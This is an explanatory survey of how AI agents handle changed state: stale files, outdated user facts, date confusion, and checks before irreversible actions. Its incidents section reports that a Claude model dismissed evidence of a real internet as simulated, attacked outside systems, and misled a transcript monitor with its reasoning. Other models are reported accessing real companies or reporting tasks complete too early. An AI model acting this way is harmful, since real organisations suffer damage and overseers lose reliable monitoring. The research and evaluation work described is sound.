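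The researchers ran both kinds of harness on 573 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-PolyBench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | Solved, ordinary harness | Solved, files reloaded | Cost change, PolyBench | Cost change, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.2% | 20.1% | −29.7% | −8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 24.6% | −44.2% | −18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% | 29.5% | −50.3% | −43.5% |
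| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 20.1% | 21.1% | −25.0% | −16.7% |

Reloading made the agents considerably cheaper to run but hardly changed how many tasks they solved. A likely reason is that only the agent was editing the files, so its outdated readings mostly caused visible errors, which it could correct. In one task, the ordinary agent read a speech-recognition file, edited it, and then tried to replace text from its first reading that no longer existed. The edit failed, and the agent needed extra steps to recover. Zheng and colleagues expect their method to help when people also edit the files, but they didn't test this.

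*StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes an intermediate approach for agents that work on documents. After each batch of edits by the agent, the harness compares hashes to find changed files and labels their extracted text as stale until the harness refreshes it. All three systems update the context only between steps, so a file can still change while the model is composing its next action.

### Changes that an agent can find only by looking

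Some experiments, like those in the "nothing done" column, give the agent no alert or repaired text, but they ask it to act instead of answering a question. In *EnvOS* (2026), an agent operates a computer, and a value silently changes between the agent's check and its final confirmation. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten trials. When the interface displayed the current value just before the confirmation, it succeeded in nine of ten. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all ten trials without the display. These results come from one task and one interface, but they suggest that models from the same company can differ greatly in whether they recheck a value before acting on it.

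*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a test in which another process edited the file a coding agent was working on. The agent preserved that edit in 99 of 99 valid runs, even though the software would often have let it overwrite the edit. It either reread the file or appended its own text. Appending preserves the other edit whether or not the agent has noticed it, so the result doesn't show that the agent noticed all 99 changes. Writing to a file may also prompt an agent to read it first, whereas answering a question doesn't.

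Preserving someone else's edit is not always right. While a coding agent is working, *SWE-Touch* (2026) inserts incorrect user edits that conflict with the task. It concludes that current models don't reliably re-inspect the changed code. An agent that left every edit by others alone would pass a test of whether it preserves edits but fail this one.

An agent may also have to discover that the rules of its environment have changed. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment to work out which factors influence the outcome, and the environment later changes. Their assessments before and after the change were identical in 36.3% of the eligible episodes. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna, a recent model. *AdaExploreBench* attributes this to agents settling on an incomplete account of how the environment works, which leaves them unable to detect a change in a factor they had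 overlooked.

### Changes that later events imply

A change often leaves traces even when nobody tells the agent about it, such as a failed booking or a remark from a user that no longer fits what they said before. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on traces like the failed booking, with 227 tasks in simulated services such as flight booking and medical deliveries. In one example, an agent has already dispatched a vehicle with insulin when the clinic announces an emergency change to its opening hours. The agent can see the new hours if it queries them, and it must then arrange a faster delivery. *STT-Arena* includes only tasks in which the change makes the original plan fail.

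Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.4% of the tasks, including 42% of the easy ones, which need at most one correction, and 24% of the hard ones. In another 30 tasks, the change made success impossible, and the agent had to recognise this and tell the user. Opus did so 52% of the time. Some of these failures would have happened without any change, because the tasks also require ordinary planning, but all four models compared did better without the changes. *SWE-Shift* (2026) has a stricter control for coding agents. It saves a run partway through and continues it twice from the same point, once with a change and once without.

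Hui and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of failure but don't count how often each occurs. In the first, "stale-state execution", the agent keeps following its plan after the world has changed. Their example fits this label poorly. An agent that had to start an irrigation run assumed that a schedule existed, was told there was none, and then tried more than 20 invented schedule names. It had never read a schedule, so its mistake was an unsupported assumption rather than a stale observation.

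In the second kind, the agent notices that something is wrong but misreads the cause. One agent tried to book a flight through Amsterdam after a new transit rule had made the passenger ineligible. The booking system's reply gave this reason, but the agent retried with differently formatted passenger numbers. It later switched to a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

In the third kind, the agent adapts correctly but stops too early. One agent had to deliver 500 vaccine doses, but its first warehouse lost cooling. It found 320 doses at a second warehouse, sent them and reported the task complete, even though a third warehouse held 200 more.

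The researchers also trained a small model with four billion weights on example runs that another model had edited so that the agent diagnosed failures, checked the state again and verified the result. The small model's score rose from 10.6% to 25.1%. Nearly half of this gain came from the impossible tasks, which make up only 13% of the benchmark, so the model may have learned in large part when to give up.

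In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of trace, remarks by a user. In one scenario, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer recommend it. In other scenarios, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment.

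The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for practical help, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning either fact. The table gives the average success rates over both types of scenario.

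| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical help | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked, Gemini and Qwen could often say that a fact was outdated, but they were less likely to take this into account when giving advice. The second question was by far the hardest for Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.4, but its low scores may overstate the problem. If a user with a broken leg later refers to riding every day, the leg may have healed. Some of the inferences are also uncertain. In one scenario, a user finds a desert scorpion in their boot and the assistant is expected to conclude that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be travelling.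 Asking the user would often be more sensible than assuming that their situation has or hasn't changed.

Like Concord, the researchers' own remedy, CUPMEM, corrects stored information before the model uses it. When a new remark arrives, a model selects which older facts to keep, replace, mark as outdated or treat as unknown. It also checks related subjects, so a remark about an injury can affect a stored fact about commuting. CUPMEM helped GPT-4o mini much more with the first two questions than with practical help, where Gemini without CUPMEM still did better.

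Even when an ordinary memory system retrieves the new remark, the model often still answers incorrectly. LightMem, the best of the existing systems tested, stores facts and retrieves those that seem relevant to a question. For the questions about practical help, it retrieved the new remark 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. When LightMem stored a new remark and also found the corresponding old fact, it marked the old fact for updating in only 3.3% of cases. The answering model then usually received both versions with no indication of which was current.

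### Correct information and wrong actions

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether missing information is the only problem, in which case an agent that knew the current state would act correctly. The agent works in a small file system, where it must archive unlocked log files and never touch locked ones. The first tool result lists whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a message announces that a background job has switched a particular file's lock, without giving the new setting. The agent can work out the new setting from the history, since each switch reverses the previous one.

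The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can write out their reasoning before a command or give the command directly. The researchers measured what share of attempts to move or delete a file targeted locked files. Without reasoning, the share was 22.8% for Qwen3-8B and 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning before each command, it was at most 2.3% and 4.8%, respectively, even when the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier steps.

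Keeping the agent's earlier notes could lead to more errors after a change. The researchers selected 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 10 of the 75 cases when the harness had removed its notes and in 31 when it had kept them. With reasoning and the notes kept, the model still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file had been switched before, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a further run, numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event halved these errors, from 26 to 13.

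To test whether giving the model the correct state would be enough, the researchers placed an accurate table of all locks directly before the command in 400 saved situations. They measured how many of the model's attempts targeted locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
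| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The table lowered the error rate but made the models attempt many more moves, so the number of forbidden moves hardly fell for one model and rose for the other. The models often moved files that the table listed as locked. Most of the errors in the full runs without reasoning were also unrelated to changes. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 forbidden actions on log files, 106 involved a file that was last stated to be "locked" and that nobody had unlocked since.

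In the table condition, the models could not reason before acting. The experiment therefore shows that correct information isn't enough for these models, but not how they would do with both the table and reasoning. Larger models might also do better. Still, a harness that only keeps the context up to date can't guarantee that the agent follows it.

Another test suggests why. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the models' reasoning between the two histories in each pair. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, and in none when it used its own reasoning. The models' commands mostly followed the conclusion in the reasoning, even when the history contradicted that conclusion. If a harness corrects a file's text but leaves an outdated conclusion in place, the agent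 may well act on the conclusion.

### Failures to notice and failures to act

These experiments show where the process fails, but their tasks and models differ too much to give one overall rate for stale-observation failures.

| Test | How the agent could learn of the change | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restored files, no message | By reading again | Doesn't notice |
| Restored files, alert | From a message naming the file | Knows of the change but doesn't read again |
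| Restored files, diff | From the old and new text | Answers wrongly despite seeing the new text |
| Simulated services | From errors and new tool results | Misreads the cause or stops too early |
| Remarks about a user's life | By inference | Accepts an outdated premise |
| Switched locks | By inference from announcements | Moves a locked file, even with the correct state in its context |

Alerts and automatic re-reading address only failures to notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common failures to notice and failures to act are, although it covers errors of every sort. In 68 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became apparent. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and acted on it in only seven. Since all of these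 runs failed, the figures leave out cases in which an agent noticed a problem and fixed it. They may also count some failures to act as failures to notice, because an agent can take in a fact without mentioning it.

When agents in that study did respond, they usually made a new plan or tried again. None of the 34 responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

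An agent can also notice a conflict and trust the wrong source. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. Of the agents' 720 choices, 90.1% followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the existing code. In one reply, Claude Code listed the differences and said that the existing code files "go against CLAUDE.md", its instruction file. Rereading both would not have helped, because the agent already had the current text of each. It needed to know which one the developers had stopped maintaining. Following the instructions was a reasonable guess, since developers write such files partly to keep agents from simply imitating the existing code.

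## Incidents and user reports from deployed and tested models

An agent can trust the wrong source when an instruction file and the code disagree. Deployed models have similarly trusted their training about the year over a log, a news report or the date in the prompt. In reports about Google's Gemini models, this mostly wasted users' time. In an Anthropic security test, however, a model cited the year 2026 as proof that its surroundings were fake and went on to harm real companies. Documented damage from files or records that changed during a task is much harder to find.

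### Gemini's rejection of the current year

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana, when he told the model the date was 17 November 2025, it insisted the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised.

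Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* likewise mentions training data that ended in 2024 and the missing internet connection. Those two facts explain why the model lacked information about 2025, but not why it rejected the information Karpathy gave it. Some doubt was reasonable, since people do forge news articles and a model without search can't check them. How much doubt is reasonable depends on how likely the model considers each year before it sees the evidence $E$:

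$$\frac{P(2025 \mid E)}{P(2024 \mid E)} = \frac{P(2025)}{P(2024)} \cdot \frac{P(E \mid 2025)}{P(E \mid 2024)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the user would certainly show such articles if it were 2025, and that one user in 100 would show forged ones if it were 2024. If the model's initial probability for 2025 is one in 1,000, the articles should raise it to only 9%, so it is still reasonable to conclude that they are probably forged. If the two years are equally likely at the start, the articles should raise the probability of 2025 to 99%. Gemini's mistake was therefore mainly its starting assumption. Google gives January 2025 as the model's cutoff, so the year could not have been 2024, and the best guess without a clock would have been a date later than January 2025.

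Search doesn't always resolve a model's confusion about the date as neatly as it did for Karpathy. Three months later, the blogger jefftk examined the reasoning behind Gemini 3 Pro's answers to questions about current events in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). The model had search results from 2026, but its reasoning described them as satire, fiction or part of a test. When he asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, which both existed, as speculation about the future.

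In one case, Gemini was asked about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. It concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated", and took the prompt's date of 12 February 2026 as further evidence of this. It then decided to answer as if the results were true. jefftk found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so in a chat these doubts mainly wasted time and tokens. But a user who read only the answers would not have known that Gemini was treating the present as hypothetical.

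The error can do more harm when the model is working on a user's files. On AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, a user called raoul gave a model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug and tried to fix it. It would not make the changes he had asked for, even after he explained that it really was 2026. Another user sensibly recommended writing the date in the prompt, but the talk-show example suggests that this won't always work.

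The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) contains similar reports about the previous generation. The first poster had asked for help with a script whose output contained dates from 2025, which the model attributed to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user replied that it was 3 April 2025, the model's reasoning listed a typo as the most likely explanation, and it answered that its "internal system clock" showed 3 April 2024. The model has no such clock and seems to have copied the day and month from the user's message, changing only the year.

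Another user in the thread was troubleshooting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The model repeatedly blamed the problem on a wrong date in the environment. The date was right, but the user didn't realise this at first and looked for the cause there. An incorrect system clock does cause faults, so the diagnosis would have sounded plausible.

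These reports show that the error occurs in ordinary work, but not how often. People post about strange conversations, not about the many in which the model accepts the date, and the posts rarely include the full prompt and settings. The reports concentrate on Gemini, perhaps partly because of how people used it. According to one reply in the thread, models in AI Studio have no tools by default, whereas those in Google's consumer app can look up the date.

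### A 2026 date as proof of a simulation

The most serious case comes from tests of whether Claude models can carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three exercises in which models entered the systems of real organisations. The prompts said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

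One of these models, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, for two reasons. It didn't recognise the organisations that had vouched for the identity of the websites it reached, although they were genuine. It also, in Anthropic's paraphrase of its reasoning, took "the calendar date of 2026 on the systems" as proof that its surroundings were staged.

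On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer analysis in which the same argument appears again. The researchers paused a copy of the run and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, on the grounds that the certificate chain (the website credentials it hadn't recognised) was fake and the clock was simulated. When they asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

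The second trace comes from an unreleased research model in another incident. After its assigned target went offline, the model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. At one point it raised the possibility that the real date was not June 2026 and that the whole test was running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". It introduced this idea with the word "unless", so the supposed false date seems to have been a way to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

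The clearest example of this argument comes from simulated tests that Anthropic ran afterwards. A model that was told the date was 1 August 2026 reasoned, "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025". It assumed the actual year was 2025 and concluded that certificates from 2026 had to be forged. The environment was in fact simulated, but the date was no evidence of that.

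Even a correct suspicion about the date would not have justified the conclusion, because a test environment can have both a wrong clock and a working internet connection. Mythos 5's environment combined a fictional company with access to the real internet. The model needed to check the connection to find out whether its actions could reach real people, and Anthropic found that it never tested this systematically.

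### How much the date contributed

The harm depended on the open internet connection, since the same reasoning in a sealed environment would have harmed nobody outside it. The prompt probably affected the model's conclusion more than the date did. It explicitly described everything the model could reach as simulated, and under that assumption a real website looks like a well-made imitation. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic wrote that a clear statement of scope would likely have kept the models off the internet altogether.

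In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had acted on a false belief. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, at least as a full account, and said it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. When the researchers showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

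The order of events also suggests that the model used the date more to justify its plan than to choose it. The model settled on the plan between its 60th and 69th actions. In a passage at action 82, it called a real attack "not okay" and then decided that the internet was probably simulated. If the date argument belongs to that passage, as the July description suggests, it came too late to be the reason for the plan, though it may have helped keep the model on course.

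To see what would have changed the model's behaviour, the researchers edited the transcript and let the model continue. Just before the model committed to the plan, they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information. The model then acknowledged in 88% of the replays that its target might be real, up from 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. When they instead added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

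Anthropic reports no replay in which only the date changed, but correcting the date alone would probably not have prevented this incident. Knowing that the year really was 2026 would at most have removed one argument that the environment was simulated, and the model did not stop even when it had stronger evidence that the internet was real. A reminder to stay within scope made the model stop in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it.

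The research model's behaviour depended more directly on what it concluded about whether its environment was real. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When the researchers replayed it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they began with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is the best evidence that a model's belief that its surroundings are not real can cause harmful actions, although the researchers wrote the model's conclusion themselves and did not derive it from a date.

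In the other two incidents, models did similar harm without doubting the date or thinking they were in a simulation. Anthropic found the last of the four incidents only in August, in January runs that its first search had missed.

| Model | What its reasoning said about the target | Recorded role of the date | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Cited as proof of staging | Malicious software on 15 outside systems, access to a company's database |
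| Research model | Part of a sealed replica, later recognised as real | Part of the replica theory | Access to one company's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | None reported | Bulk download of user data, deletion of an account |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Set up for the exercise | None reported | Changed settings, access to one person's information |

Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested, which was built from Claude Opus 4.8 to check transcripts after the fact for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about half of the actions.

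Mythos 5 may have been especially prone to this because many training environments really are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right during training. Another possible reason is that Anthropic removed some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

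A separate incident in July 2026 makes it less likely that correct information would have been enough. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes an attempted attack on a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning. But the model also kept attempting attacks after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the test. Kumari's account doesn't mention the date as a factor.

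### Damage from state that had changed

Few if any public incident records clearly show an agent overwriting, deleting or deploying something real because a file, branch or service had changed after the agent read it. To show this, a record must include what the agent originally read, when the later change happened, and an action that relied on the old reading. Accounts of deletions usually focus on the action. Without the other two details, readers can't distinguish a stale observation from a wrong guess, an ignored instruction or a misunderstanding about permission.

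This scarcity is only weak evidence that such damage is rare. If an agent overwrites a colleague's bug fix, the change looks like an ordinary edit, and the team may not notice until the bug returns. A conditional write would at least leave a refusal in the log. Even intrusions can go unnoticed. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

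After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe as the four, which comprise seven runs. This result gives some indication of how often its models caused serious harm on the internet in those settings, but not of how often a model rejected the date or used an outdated file without such consequences, because the scan wasn't designed to find those errors.

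When Claude Opus 4.7 deleted an account, the damage was real but had a different cause. The model had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The report gives no sign that a record had changed since the model read it, so rereading the record would not have helped. In replays, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of cases. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

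In two of the other incidents, something did change during the task, but the agents noticed. The research model's target was a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the model found that the machine was gone, it went looking for it and reached the real internet and other companies' systems. This resembles the cases in the simulated services where agents detected a change but misread its cause or responded badly.

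The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer finish the exercise and tried to end it, but an error in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the exercise seven more times while still looking for other ways to reach the target, until it got into an outside organisation's machine.

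In both cases, the agent needed permission to stop more than it needed a fresh reading. Anthropic tested this on the research model by adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started from the model's later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

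## Theory and tests of checking state at the moment of action

Rereading would probably not have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's tests. It would have saved the colleague's bug fix in the billing example, where the agent's reading of the branch was 38 minutes old when it pushed. But every check takes time and tokens, and a short calculation shows when one is worth making. The system that receives the change has to close the gap that remains between the check and the action.

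### When a check pays

Suppose other people change a resource $r$ times an hour on average, at times that don't depend on each other or on the agent. To find the chance that something has changed in the time $t$ since the agent's last reading, divide $t$ into $n$ short intervals. Each contains a change with a probability of about $rt/n$, so the chance that none of them does is about $(1 - rt/n)^n$. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches $e^{-rt}$. The chance of at least one change is therefore $1 - e^{-rt}$. If acting on an outdated reading costs $L$ and a check costs $c$, the check pays when

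$$(1 - e^{-rt})\,L > c$$

Suppose colleagues change a branch 0.5 times an hour, the agent read it two hours ago, and a mistaken overwrite would lose the team four hours of work. Then $rt = 1$, the chance that the branch has changed is 63%, and the expected loss is about 2.5 hours. If the agent reads the branch again two seconds before it writes, the expected loss falls to about four seconds.

The formula can also be solved for the age at which a reading becomes worth checking:

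$$t^* = -\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\Big(1 - \frac{c}{L}\Big)$$

If a check takes the equivalent of five seconds, the agent should check this branch again when its last reading is only a few seconds old. If the mistake would take one minute to repair instead of four hours, the reading can be about ten minutes old before a check is worthwhile. If repairing the mistake takes less effort than checking, a check is never worthwhile. This is the argument against calling a tool before every reply, as some agents did in TicToc.

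The calculation assumes that the agent will act on what it finds. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes the general point that measuring how much has changed is useful only if the result could alter the agent's decision. An agent that would push anyway gains nothing from looking first. In the file-lock experiment, models moved files listed as locked in an accurate table they could see, so a check without reasoning would have helped those models little.

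A check can also be wrong, because a remote service may answer from a copy that hasn't yet received the latest update. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore lets a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. Since a check only reads state, the harness can safely repeat it until it gets a definite answer.

How reliable a check must be depends on what is at stake. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act, check first, or decline to act at a fixed cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the state has changed and $q$ the chance that the check gives the right answer. After a check that reports no change, the remaining chance of a change is

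$$p^+ = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

Suppose the agent in the invented case could ask the colleague instead, which takes 15 minutes, and that its check is right 95% of the time. If the check finds no change, there is still an 8% chance that the branch has changed, and going ahead would lose 20 minutes on average. The agent should therefore ask whatever the check finds, so the check is a waste. If the check is right 99% of the time and finds no change, the expected loss is four minutes, and the agent can go ahead. A perfect check would be worth up to 5.5 minutes, because it would save the agent from asking in the 37% of cases in which nothing had changed.

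### Why irreversible actions need a check

The loss $L$ depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the mistake. If the colleague still has a copy of the bug fix, restoring it might take ten minutes. If nobody has a copy, someone has to find and fix the bug again. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot, whose user can read a wrong answer and discard it before anything outside the conversation changes. It adds that an early irreversible step also limits later corrections, so the loss can be much larger than the damage from that step alone.

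*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility. Its experiments with files, Git and a database show that recovery depends on whether something saved the earlier state and on what has changed since. Restoring an old copy of a file, for example, can erase edits that other people made after the mistake.

Tools' own labels are a poor guide. For 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, the label implied a different class from the one they had assigned. Their classes are also uncertain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched them. Still, in all 29 recorded runs where Waghmare and Sufi could tie an attack to a particular action, a guard based on the classes held that action for approval. A simpler rule that only separates reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added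 nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

Checking is worthwhile before an irreversible action mainly because it takes seconds and does no damage, while the loss it may prevent is large and permanent. The best experimental support comes from a related problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that are falsely accused of mistakes by users and often respond by undoing correct work. One remedy was a gate in the harness that blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate reduced the score for this over-correction from 41.9 to 11.9.

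A written rule that required the same evidence did nearly as well, with a score of 13.2. It worked better than prompts did in most of the experiments on dates and elapsed time, perhaps because it named both the actions it covered and the evidence it required. But the gate doesn't depend on the agent remembering the rule.

### Where the calculation fails

An agent rarely knows the rate $r$. It can estimate it from a record of past changes, such as Git's log, but a short record is weak evidence. Even if colleagues change a branch 0.5 times an hour on average, a six-hour period will pass without a change about 5% of the time.

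Changes also come in bursts. Twelve changes a day average 0.5 an hour, but if the team makes them all in one four-hour stretch, the rate during that stretch is three an hour. The probability that a two-hour-old reading is out of date then rises from 63% to 99.8%. An agent that has just seen a change therefore has reason to expect another soon.

The formula doesn't apply if someone times the change on purpose. A person who can tell when the agent has checked can make the change right afterwards, so shortening the gap from two hours to two seconds makes little difference.

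Finally, the formula treats every change as harmful. If only one change in ten would make the planned action wrong, the relevant rate is $r/10$, and the 63% falls to about 10%. An agent that can tell harmful changes from harmless ones needs fewer checks and abandons less work. The tests of conditional writes show that this distinction can be hard to write down.

### The check-to-use gap

A model can't check and act in the same instant. After the harness adds a new reading to the context, the model has to process it and write the next tool call, which the harness then carries out. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observing the screen and acting on it for agents that operate a desktop computer. On Android phones, the figures range from about 4 to 15 seconds. If a screen changes by itself once a minute, it will change during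 a 6.51-second gap in about 10% of steps.

Their remedy, NightWatch, adds a small model with 0.8 billion weights that watches the screen while the large one thinks. It is built around a narrower idea of staleness than a difference between two readings. Let $v(a, s)$ be 1 if action $a$ is valid on screen $s$ and 0 if it isn't. An action that the agent chose after observing $o$ is stale at the moment of execution if

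$$v(a, o) > v(a, s_{\text{now}})$$

A click becomes stale if a dialog now covers the button, but not if only a clock in the corner of the screen has changed. When the small model classifies the target as gone or covered, the harness discards the click and the agent looks at the screen again.

On 49 web tasks with changing pages, NightWatch raised a large agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, the rate was about the same with and without it (68.0% and 66.3%). NightWatch also interrupts outdated reasoning and shortens waiting times, so the web result doesn't show how much discarding stale actions contributed. The small model also takes time to judge a screen, so a shorter gap remains between observation and action.

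Security researchers have studied this gap for decades, because an attacker can get around a program's check of a file by changing the file after the program checks it but before the program uses it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study the gap in language-model agents, in *Mind the Gap*. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 office and travel tasks, such as reading a calendar and then acting on what it contains. They judged that 56 of the tasks allow a harmful change between two tool calls.

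They combined three defences: rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks, monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls, and fusing such pairs into one tool so that the model doesn't run between the two steps. Together, these reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks. Fusing had a clearer effect, since it shortened the gap between the steps by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

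According to the formula, shortening the gap by 95% allows about 95% fewer random changes. The shorter gap gives much less protection against an attacker who can act within the remaining 0.08 seconds. The study also counted sequences in which a change could do harm, but did not make such changes to observe the results.

### Checking and writing in one step

To remove the gap, the system that stores the data has to do the check itself, as part of the write. H. T. Kung and John Robinson described one way to do this in 1981, called optimistic concurrency control. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes it as having separate phases for reading, validation and writing. A program reads what it needs without locking anything and prepares its changes privately. Before the changes take effect, the database validates them by checking whether the data the program read has since been overwritten. If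 it has, the program starts again.

Processors apply the same idea to a single memory cell with an instruction called compare-and-swap, which stores a new value only if the cell still holds the value the program expects. Web services can make a similar check with the HTTP header If-Match. The server sends a version tag with each document, the client returns the tag with its edit, and the server rejects the edit if the tag no longer matches.

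In a database, a conditional write can be a single statement. Here an agent wants to promote a snapshot (a saved copy of a dataset) to be the official one, having read it as version 17:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = TRUE, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 42
  AND version = 17;
```

If another process has changed the snapshot in the meantime, its version is 18, so no row meets the condition and the database updates zero rows. The database returns that count, so the harness can detect that the write failed. No other process can alter the row between the test and the update.

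### Harmful and harmless changes

The last line of that statement stops the write after any change to the snapshot, including one that doesn't matter. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these unnecessary stops. Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on company infrastructure, including restarting a job, deleting a stored file, granting a role and disabling a former employee's account. For each operation, they wrote matched pairs of changes, one harmful and one harmless.

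For the snapshot, the harmful change is a failed validation, which raises the version from 17 to 18 and makes promotion wrong. One harmless change is an update to an audit field, which also raises the version to 18 but doesn't affect whether promotion is right. In another harmless case, a process writes a note elsewhere in the database and the version stays at 17.

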